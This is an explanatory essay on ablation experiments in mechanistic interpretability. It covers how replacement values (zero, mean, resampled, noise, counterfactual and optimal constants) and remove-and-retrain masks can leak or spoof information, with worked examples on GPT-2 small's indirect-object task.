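# Can ablation experiments reveal smuggled information, and can they smuggle it themselves?

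## What does an ablation experiment claim to show, and what counts as smuggling?

An ablation experiment removes or overwrites part of a neural network, or part of an explanation of one, and measures what changes. Both the word and the reasoning come from surgery. If a patient loses speech after surgeons remove a piece of brain, that piece had something to do with speech. Ablation is a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a pattern inside a network can track a concept even when the network doesn't use the pattern. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the pattern and see what happens to the output.

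The inference works only if the ablation removes the information completely. Sometimes the information still reaches the output by a route the experimenter thought was closed.

### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Every step between the text and the logits produces lists of numbers, and the numbers that one part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same after training.

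GPT-2 small is a transformer, so it keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes an output from the current list and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

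An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the heads within a layer work in parallel. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. An experimenter can ablate a head, an MLP, a single neuron, a whole layer, or one direction in the space of activations, all of which this report calls components.

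Because the residual stream is a sum, an ablation can remove one head's output without changing what the others have written up to that point. The same property makes it hard to remove information completely. Elhage and colleagues note that information, once added, persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. If a head copies a name from the start of a sentence to its end, ablating the head removes the copy but leaves the original name at its own position, where other heads can still read it.

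One more operation matters, because it ties the components together. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced a rescaling step that transformers apply to the stream before a layer reads it. In the notation of *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), each number $x_i$ in the list becomes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in that list and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow. The denominator depends on everything in the stream. Suppose one component writes (1, −1, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 0, 3, −3). The sum has variance 5, so the first number reaches the next layer as about 0.45. Ablate the second component and the variance falls to 0.5, and that same first number now arrives as 1.41. The first component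 did exactly what it did before, and the next layer receives its signal three times as strong.

### One ablation, step by step

Much of this work has used one small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task, because the right answer is one token, which makes scoring easy, and because the sentences vary only in ways the experimenter controls.

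The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the intact model. A difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as whatever makes the model expect a name at all, cancels out.

Now suppose someone suspects that a particular head in the tenth layer carries "John" to the end of the prompt. The experiment goes like this:

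1. Run the intact model on the prompt and record the logits.
2. Pick the activation to remove, in this case the head's output at the last token, "to".
3. Choose a replacement value, which might be zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from some other prompt.
4. Run the model again on the same prompt, overwrite the head's output with the replacement when the computation gets there, and let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
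5. Compare the new logits with the old ones, and average over many prompts.

Li and Janson call the resulting drop in performance the ablation loss gap,

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the intact model, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}$ is the model with component $\mathcal{A}$ ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the average loss. They count any departure from the intact model's own predictions as loss. Others score against the correct answer, which is a slightly different question: a model can depart from its usual prediction and be more correct for it.

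### Removing one part, or removing everything else

The meaning of the gap depends on how much the experimenter removed. If the preference for "John" collapses when one head is removed, that head was necessary, at least on these prompts and with the rest of the model in place. Researchers often ablate every component in turn to find candidates.

The other design starts with a small candidate set of components. The experimenter ablates all the others and checks whether the preference for "John" survives. If it does, the set was sufficient. A small set of components and connections that passes this test for some behaviour is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues define a circuit's output as the model's logits after they knock out everything outside the circuit.

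A component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates. Suppose components A and B feed an output. If the output needs only one of them (an OR gate), removing A changes nothing because B still works, though A alone would have been enough. If the output needs both (an AND gate), removing A breaks it, but so does keeping A and removing B. A researcher who ran only the removal test would dismiss A in the OR gate, even though A contributes to the output.

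Heimersheim and Nanda focus on activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. Pasting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while pasting a normal activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. But "sufficient" is weaker here than in the circuit design, because a patched activation carries the effects of everything that went into it. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron to combine the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is also needed, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the information the head copied.

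Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how close the circuit's logit difference comes to the full model's. Zhao reserves the word for something harder to establish, that the explanation tracks the computation the model actually uses. Interpretability researchers want faithfulness in Zhao's sense, but an output that survives ablation is only evidence for it, because two different computations can give the same answer on every prompt in a test set.

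### The premise, and how it fails

Both designs rest on the same premise: the removed information is gone, and the replacement added nothing else.

Li and Janson define precisely what it means for the information to be gone. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Overwriting an activation with zero meets this definition, but adding random noise to it does not, because the sum still contains the original activation.

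A replacement value that is independent of the prompt can still add misleading information. Suppose the replacement is the head's activation from a randomly chosen prompt about Alice and Bob. That value contains no information about John, so the ablation is total, but it may add a signal for "Alice" to the stream. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of what the component was contributing. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may contradict what the other components supply and push later activations into states that never came up in training. The loss gap includes both kinds of damage, although only deletion measures how much the component contributed.

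And a total ablation secures only the one slot that the experimenter overwrote. John's name may still travel through another head.

Smuggling, or a leak, occurs when information reaches the output by a route that the experimenter's interpretation assumes is closed. Whether a route counts as a leak therefore depends on the interpretation as well as the network. For example, a second head that also carries "John" becomes a leak when someone ablates the first head, sees no change in the output, and takes this as proof that the first head contributes nothing. False information can also leak, as when "Alice" enters through a slot that the experimenter thinks is empty.

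### Counting what gets through

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable tells about another. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty in a variable $C$, which in bits is $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$. The mutual information between $C$ and another variable $M$ is the uncertainty about $C$ that disappears once $M$ is known:

$$I(C;M) = H(C) - H(C \mid M)$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so Li and Janson's condition for a total ablation is equivalent to zero mutual information between the replacement value and the input.

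*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that shows why the measure is useful. Each picture in a set contains one object, which is on the left in half of the pictures and on the right in the others. The task is to tell which side the object is on. To test whether the object's pixels matter, an experimenter covers them with a blank in every picture and trains a new classifier on the covered pictures. The classifier can still get every picture right, because the blank is on the same side as the object was. Since accuracy hasn't changed, the experimenter concludes that the object's pixels were unimportant, when in fact they were the only ones that mattered.

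Before anyone looks at the blank, the object is equally likely to be on either side, so $H(C)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the blank's position removes all of that uncertainty, so $I(C;M)$ is also 1 bit, which is all the task requires. If the blank lands on the object's side only nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits, and a classifier that goes by the blank is right 90% of the time. If a coin flip decides where the blank goes, the mutual information is zero. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) bases its image tests on this last case, choosing what to cover independently of both the picture and its class.

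Mutual information measures what information is available, though, and a network may not use it. A classifier that had never seen a blank in training might not infer anything from its position. In the example, retraining the classifier turns the available bit into a leak. Zero mutual information is more conclusive, because then no classifier, however trained, could infer the side from the blank's position alone.

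The smuggling in this example is unintentional. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, and if the position of a blank helps with that, the network comes to depend on it. The experimenter put the blank where the object was because that was the sensible place for it. Zhao similarly warns that if the two prompts used in patching differ in more than the intended respect, a patch may recover the score "for an accidental reason".

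A leak misleads in different ways depending on the experiment's design. When the experimenter removes one component, a leak preserves the output, so the component looks unimportant. When the experimenter removes everything except a proposed circuit, a leak lets the removed parts keep contributing to the output, so the circuit looks like a complete explanation. Spoofing tends to have the opposite effect, because the added damage makes a component look more important than it is or a good circuit look broken.

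### Ablation as the detector

In all of these cases, the ablation introduces the smuggled information or at least lets it through. Researchers also use ablation to look for leaks that existed before any experiment, which requires a place where information is supposed to be readable.

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "has a hooked beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone, so that a person can see the reasons for the prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a score can also encode other concepts, or details that no label mentions, because the usual training does nothing to prevent it. Text can also serve as the bottleneck. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description.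 Because the training optimises the reconstruction, the second model could in principle rely on features of the text that have little to do with its meaning.

The test in both settings is to remove what the scores or the text openly state and see whether the later stage still gets its answer. In a circuit experiment, a surviving answer counts as success, but here it is evidence that something undeclared carried the answer through. As before, this inference assumes that the ablation removed all of the declared content. If a trace remained, the answer would survive because of it, and the result would look the same.

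## Can the replacement value carry a signal?

An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and later layers compute from that value just as they would from a real activation. A replacement meant to be blank can therefore carry information. The ablation is incomplete if this information is true of the current prompt, while false information makes the damage larger than the component's actual contribution.

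Write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the activation that component $\mathcal{A}$ produces on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,a)$ for the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter overwrites that activation with $a$. Six rules for choosing $a$ cover most of the work that Li and Janson survey, their own proposal included:

| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Depends on the current prompt? |
|---|---|---|
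| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim\mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{A}(X')]$ | No |
| Resample | $\mathcal{A}(X')$ | No |
| Gaussian noise | $\mathcal{A}(x)+Z$ | Yes |
| Counterfactual | $\mathcal{A}(\pi(x))$ | Yes |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(X,a)]$ | No |

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts for the task, $X'$ is a prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ independently of $x$, $Z$ is random noise, and $\pi$ is a rule that maps each prompt to an altered version. The loss $\ell(x,a)$ compares the ablated output $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,a)$ with the intact output $\mathcal{M}(x)$.

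### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Zero can't contain anything about the prompt, but it has no special meaning inside most networks. Suppose a head's output along some direction is near 5 and rises to 6 when a name occurs twice. During training, the later layers have adjusted to the 5. Zeroing the head removes the one informative unit, but it also removes the constant offset of 5. Wang and colleagues suspected a problem like this when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they switched to averages. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing reduced the accuracy of circuits on one task to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little signal for checking an effect that had appeared with resampled activations.

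Zero would be a neutral replacement value if the network had been trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero at each step, so that later layers come to treat zero as an absence. Li and Janson see two problems with this option. Retraining produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy, because any component might be missing at any step, and a network that spreads each job over many components is harder to analyze.

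The mean keeps the offset of 5 and removes only the variation around it. It is provably the best constant if the loss is squared distance and the output is a linear function of the activation, $Wa+b$, where $W$ doesn't depend on the activation. The expected loss is then $\mathbb{E}\|W(a-\mathcal{A}(X))\|^2$, which the mean activation minimises. Li and Janson derive this but point out that real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. For example, if a component encodes three equally common answers as −1, 0 and +1, the mean is 0, which later layers can't distinguish from the middle answer.

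Resampling avoids values that the component never produces, but the replacement value comes from another prompt and may conflict with the current one. Li and Janson show how much this matters by comparing two tasks. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts have the same form, so a resampled prompt differs from the current one only in the noun and the years, and the loss from resampling is fairly low. The indirect-object prompts come from many templates, so a value taken from the position of a name may land on a verb, and the loss is much higher.

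### What noise and altered prompts leave in

In symbols, Li and Janson's condition for a total ablation is

$$\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}(X) = \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, A) \quad\text{for some random } A \text{ with } A \perp X,$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. Constants satisfy this trivially, and so does a resampled activation. An ablation is *partial* if $A$ may depend on $X$, which is true of added noise and of counterfactual replacement.

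*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual way to add noise. The experimenter adds it to the embeddings of the tokens that matter, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Embeddings are the lists of numbers that encode tokens at the input. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

Noise three times as large as the signal can still leave a token identifiable. An embedding in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,600 numbers. If each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the embeddings of two unrelated tokens lie about $\sqrt{2\cdot 1600}\,\sigma \approx 57\sigma$ apart. The noise along the line that joins them has a standard deviation of only $3\sigma$, so the distance between the tokens is still 19 times the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who knew both embeddings could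 tell, almost without error, which one the noise was added to.

A language model is not built to decode noisy embeddings, so it will recover less than this, but it does seem to recover something. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is very sensitive to the noise level, and that with slightly weaker noise the model can still produce the right completion. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts for which its average probability for the right answer was 30.6%. That probability fell to 12.3% when they added noise to the subject's tokens, and to 8.7% when they used a fitted constant instead. They fitted the constant for a somewhat different score, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but some information about the subject surviving the noise would explain the difference.

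The same noise also introduces an effect of its own. Wang and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small helps with the indirect-object task by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise, that head appeared to hurt performance. Its attention between the two mentions had largely disappeared, probably because a first-layer head receives the noisy embeddings directly. The anomaly did not occur when they swapped in another name instead of adding noise.

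The label "Gaussian" can be misleading here. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also uses a Gaussian replacement, but it swaps the whole activation for a sample from a distribution with the component's usual mean and standard deviation, so none of the original activation remains.

Counterfactual replacement deliberately leaves some information in. In the Greater-Than task, the altered prompt has a first year ending in "01", which makes every two-digit completion about equally valid. The replacement activation still reflects the noun, the century and the form of the sentence, so it conflicts less with the surrounding activations than a resampled one would. However, the experiment tests only the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that deal with who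 the leader is, but not the ones that make the answer a country.

An ablation that doesn't meet the definition of total isn't always flawed, because it can still be total with respect to the fact that the experiment is about. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with three unrelated random names. An activation from such a prompt still depends on the original prompt's template but not on the original names, so it has zero mutual information with the right name as long as the original names are independent of the template.

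Counterfactual replacement goes wrong if the altered prompt preserves information from which the answer follows. Li and Janson illustrate the method with a prompt in which the names appear in the order Alice, Bob, Alice and an altered prompt in which the order is Charlie, David, Charlie. The names change, but the repeated name still comes first, so the answer is still the second name. Wang and colleagues found that some heads pass on the position of the repeated name. If an experimenter ablated such a head with a value from the Charlie prompt, later heads would still receive the correct position and could copy "Bob" from the intact part of the sentence. The loss gap would be close to zero, and the head would appear not to matter even though the answer depends on it.

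Suppose the experimenter instead swaps the roles, changing Alice, Bob, Alice to Alice, Bob, Bob, as Zhang and Nanda do with their indirect-object prompts. The replacement then indicates the wrong position every time. If the answer is equally likely to come first or second, the replacement still has one full bit of mutual information with the correct position, which is always the other one. The unmodified network uses the indicated position and gives the wrong name. A network retrained on such inputs could learn to choose the opposite position, as the classifier in the earlier example learned to use the blank.

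### Losing a fact and inserting a false one

Independence protects against true information about the prompt, but not against false information. Li and Janson separate spoofing from deletion with a model that has only two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. The intact model outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on $x$ and (0, 1) on $x'$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the intact prediction $p$ with the ablated prediction $q$:

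$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the ablation only deletes information, the model has no basis for choosing and should output (0.5, 0.5). The loss on $x$ is then $1\cdot\log(1/0.5)=\log 2$, which is one bit, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the experimenter instead runs the model on $x$ but inserts $\mathcal{A}(x')$, the model outputs (0, 1), with full confidence in the wrong answer. The loss is then $\log(1/0)$, which is infinite, even though the model has lost the same single bit as before.

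The contrast between deletion and resampling remains when the model is slightly less certain. If it assigns 99% probability to the right answer, pure deletion raises the loss by about 0.64. If the two inputs are equally common, resampling picks the right input half the time by chance, which leaves the loss unchanged. The other half of the time it inserts the wrong one, which raises the loss by about 4.50. The average increase is 2.25, about three and a half times the increase from deletion, even though a resampled value contains no information about the current input. Treating this increase as a measure of what the component contributed would overestimate the contribution by that factor.

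Researchers more often describe this problem as the ablation taking the model "off distribution", into states that training never produced. Zhang and Nanda explain the effects of noise this way. Li and Janson find the description both too strict and too loose for activations inside a network. It is too strict because the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any edit produces a combination that never occurred, and many such combinations are harmless. It is too loose because an ablation can produce a wrong answer even when every state is ordinary. In the two-input model, $\mathcal{A}(x')$ is an ordinary activation, and if it is the only thing that distinguishes the inputs, every later state is ordinary as well.

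### The best constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the ablated component. If two ablations both remove all information about the prompt and one of them does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information. So they propose using the replacement that does the least damage. They search only among constants, which is enough because no total ablation, random or otherwise, can have a smaller loss gap than the best constant.

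To prove this, let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the replacement is always $a$:

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(X,a)]$$

By definition, $a^*$ is the value at which $g$ is smallest. Take any total ablation with a random replacement $A$, and average its loss in two stages, first over prompts for each fixed value of $A$ and then over the values of $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\ell(X,A)\,\big|\,A\big]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{A}[g(A)]\;\geq\; g(a^*)$$

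The equality holds because $A$ is independent of $X$, so fixing $A$ doesn't change which prompts are likely. The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides turns the losses into loss gaps, which completes the proof.

The first step fails without independence. An experimenter who "replaces" an activation with itself gets a gap of zero, which a constant usually can't match. Because counterfactual values also lack this independence, the theorem doesn't establish whether the best constant or a counterfactual value will have the smaller gap.

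For any total ablation, all of the excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, because the optimal constant does less damage while revealing no more about the prompt. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing. Li and Janson concede that if a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that expresses uncertainty. The component with the values −1, 0 and +1 could be an example, since every possible replacement value might push the model toward some particular output.

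The guarantee depends on conditions that experiments can easily fail to meet. It concerns the true minimum, but Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop before reaching that minimum. It holds for the distribution of prompts on which the experimenter fits the constant. And if the competing replacement varies between token positions, the constant must be allowed to vary too. When Li and Janson test whole circuits, they use a single constant per component for all positions, so the theorem no longer ensures that they will beat a mean taken position by position, although they do in their tests.

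### Results on the indirect-object task

Li and Janson ablated the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured each loss gap in several ways. One way used a counterfactual mean, which averages a component's activations over altered prompts.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gap |
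|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation. Any study that ranked components by these gaps was ranking them largely by how badly the network reacts to a foreign value. But the rankings were distorted less than the gap sizes. Mean and resample ablation order the components much as counterfactual replacement does, with correlations above 0.8, while the correlation for zero ablation is only 0.59.

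Li and Janson use counterfactual replacement as the benchmark because it shares most tokens with the original prompt and so should produce the least clash of the older methods. This is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.907 with a partial ablation shows only that two methods agree, and one of them may leak information.

In the table, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but only about 12% when both gaps are averaged over all components (0.0035 against 0.0296). Both figures can be right only if the two methods disagree heavily on some components with large counterfactual gaps, which are the ones a researcher would pick out for study. Spoofing is a plausible explanation. If a head copies names, its counterfactual value contains some other name, so the ablation promotes a wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

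The differences are also large when everything outside a circuit is removed. Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections between components. With optimal constants in place of the removed parts, the best circuit had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations. They take this as a sign that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. They acknowledge that the fitted constants might instead bring out mechanisms the intact model doesn't use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms.

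### What a constant can still contain

Total ablation guarantees that the replacement value doesn't distinguish one prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ from another, but the value can still contain anything that all the prompts share. Mutual information doesn't measure this shared content, because a fact that is the same for every prompt has zero entropy.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when choosing which prompts to average over. Every indirect-object prompt repeats one name, so replacing a head's output with its average over those prompts would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, none of which recurs. Those prompts still lead up to a name, so the average can preserve the information that a name should come next.

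Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate the effect on a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly, because Tracr compiled a short program into its weights without any training. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head in the second layer matters only because it supplies the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so an activation resampled from another input supplies the same position and the output doesn't change. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information. An experimenter will therefore leave the connection out of the circuit when resampling but have to keep it when zeroing.

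Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task", so they don't regard either answer as the true one. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit is supposed to include whatever decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it only has to pick the right name. On this view, information that survives a mean ablation is a leak only if the experimenter's interpretation assumes it was removed. Published circuits get different scores when researchers change the replacement value.

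Averages can also keep more than the background common to all prompts if the experimenter computes them within groups. The finer the groups, the more information each average carries about the prompts in its group.

Li and Janson encountered an extreme case by accident when they took a separate mean for each token position. The indirect-object prompts differ in length, and only the longest one reaches the last position. The mean there is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation changes nothing. They fixed this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. A weaker version of the problem affects any small sample that includes the current prompt. For example, an average over ten prompts contains a tenth of the activation it is supposed to replace.

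Wang and colleagues averaged activations within each of their 15 templates, because the same position may contain a verb in one template and a name in another. Each replacement therefore reveals the template, which gives up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits about the prompt. That is harmless unless the template is related to the answer, as it would be if the answer came first in some templates and second in the rest.

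A replacement value averaged within each class carries the class label. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an experimenter replaces an activation in each positive review with the average over positive reviews, and likewise for the negative ones. This removes the differences between reviews of the same class but keeps the label. If there are equally many reviews of each kind, the replacement contains the entire bit that the task requires. Li and Janson criticise a more extreme method, in which De Cao and colleagues fitted a separate replacement vector for each input. The fitted vector can contain specific information about the tokens it replaces.

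### A constant that knows the odds

Fitting a single constant to the whole dataset avoids all these groupings, but the fit itself can introduce information. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and one component determines the answer. The component writes +5 if the correct answer is yes and −5 if it is no, and the model uses that number as the log-odds of "yes". The model is then always right, with 99.3% confidence and a loss of 0.007 against the correct answers. In the experimenter's dataset, 90% of the answers are yes.

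The mean activation is $0.9\cdot 5 - 0.1\cdot 5 = 4$. The best constant is $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$, which makes the model give "yes" a probability of exactly 90% on every prompt. The last column keeps these replacements, including the resampling pool, and tests them on new data in which half the answers are yes:

| Replacement | Value written | Loss, 90% yes | Loss, 50% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
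| Mean | 4 | 0.42 | 2.02 |
| Resample | 5 or −5 | 0.91 | 2.51 |
| Optimal | 2.2 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

All four ablations are total. With the optimal constant, the model always favours "yes" and is still right 90% of the time on the original data. The component determines every answer, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy, which fell from 100% to 90%, might conclude that it does little. The constant contains no information about any particular prompt, but it contains the base rate, which was fitted from the data. On balanced data, that base rate is wrong and the loss almost quadruples.

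Whether this is a leak depends, again, on what the experimenter wants to conclude. The loss of 0.33 is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 variable, which is how much the component contributes for someone who already knows the base rate. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question about the best possible performance without the component. It is misleading as a description of how the intact model works, because there the base rate reaches the output only through the component.

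Zero is neutral in this example because log-odds of zero mean even odds, but it may not be neutral at an arbitrary place in a real network. The mean contains the base rate too and exaggerates it, giving "yes" a probability of 98%.

### What later work has made of optimal ablation

Researchers have adopted the method, but it hasn't become the standard. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and other mechanisms, includes it as one source of replacement values, with two changes. First, *MIB* fits each component's constant separately, before the search for a circuit begins. Li and Janson fitted the constants jointly, arguing that the best values depend on which other components are missing. Second, *MIB* minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance to the intact model's predictions. A constant fitted to the task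 data this way can encode the base rate of the correct answers even where the intact model's predictions don't reflect it.

More recent papers often still use the older replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary and lists optimal ablation among the alternatives, but it runs its main experiments with zero and repeats them with the mean over altered prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which looks for heads that take over when others fail, finds that its ranking is stable across zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacements. That supports the ranking but doesn't settle how large the effects are, because in Li and Janson's results the older total ablations agreed fairly well on the order of components while overstating the gaps several times over.

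The hardest test so far is in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which checks whether a circuit reproduces the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For each circuit, the researchers fitted all the constants jointly, with one constant per component for every position. This brought some circuits for completing Python documentation closer to the full model, but large disagreements remained on the indirect-object task. A poor choice of constant is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the indirect-object circuits fail to match the model.

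The same paper also tried mean and resampled replacements conditioned on the model's errors. With these replacements, the circuits reproduced more of the model's exact mistakes on the indirect-object task. It is hard to attribute this gain to the circuits, because an activation taken from prompts that the model gets wrong may itself push the output towards a wrong answer, much as an average over positive reviews pushes it towards "positive".

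## Can the pattern of what was removed give the answer away?

Li and Janson's definition of a total ablation covers the value that goes into a slot but not the choice of slot. This is safe when an experimenter ablates the same attention head on every prompt. In some experiments, though, the choice of slot depends on the input, so the position of a blank can carry information even if every blank contains the same value.

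A feature attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced a model's output. Researchers have many such methods, which often disagree, so they need a way to test which scores to trust.

### Deleting what an explanation calls important

The usual test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those pixels. The test can also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high for as long as possible.

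A fall in accuracy is ambiguous, however. A classifier trained on whole photographs has never seen one full of grey holes, and the holes themselves may confuse it. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to deal with this. The procedure, as Song, Cha and Seo set it out in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026), goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
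2. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image, for whichever class the classifier predicts.
3. In each image, overwrite the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with a fixed value.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better score for the attribution method.

By step 5 the new classifier has been trained on many inputs with holes, so the holes no longer disrupt its predictions. But it may also have learned to infer the answer from the pattern of holes.

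Suppose a classifier labels pictures as cats or dogs. An explainer marks the leftmost pixel as the most important whenever the classifier predicts "cat", and the rightmost pixel whenever it predicts "dog". Both pixels are background, so the explanation is worthless. Half of the pictures show cats, and the classifier is right 95% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible on these pictures.

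ROAR deletes the marked pixel. As with the covered objects in the first section, the new classifier can predict the label from the side the blank is on. It will be right 95% of the time, because the blank's position reveals the first classifier's prediction. ROAR counts high accuracy against an explanation, so the worthless explainer gets a bad score. The reverse test keeps only the marked pixel and blanks the rest. The new classifier is still right 95% of the time, from one background pixel, but now that accuracy makes the explainer look nearly perfect.

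### Separating the pixels from the mask

Rong and colleagues split the result of such a test into what the new classifier can learn from the remaining pixels and what it can learn from the mask. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The information that $M$ and $x'$ jointly carry about $C$ is the same whichever of them one looks at first:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x')$$

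Rearranging gives their decomposition:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome determines how accurate the new classifier can be, and the feature information is the part the test should measure. The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the blanks are plainly visible, the image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the outcome. Rong and colleagues call it *class information leakage* when the mask information exceeds the mitigator, $I(C;M) > I(C;M\mid x')$.

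In the reversed cat-and-dog test, the one remaining pixel is background, so the feature information is zero. The blanks are visible, so the mitigator is zero too. The whole outcome is therefore the 0.71 bits of information from the mask, which predicts the class with 95% accuracy.

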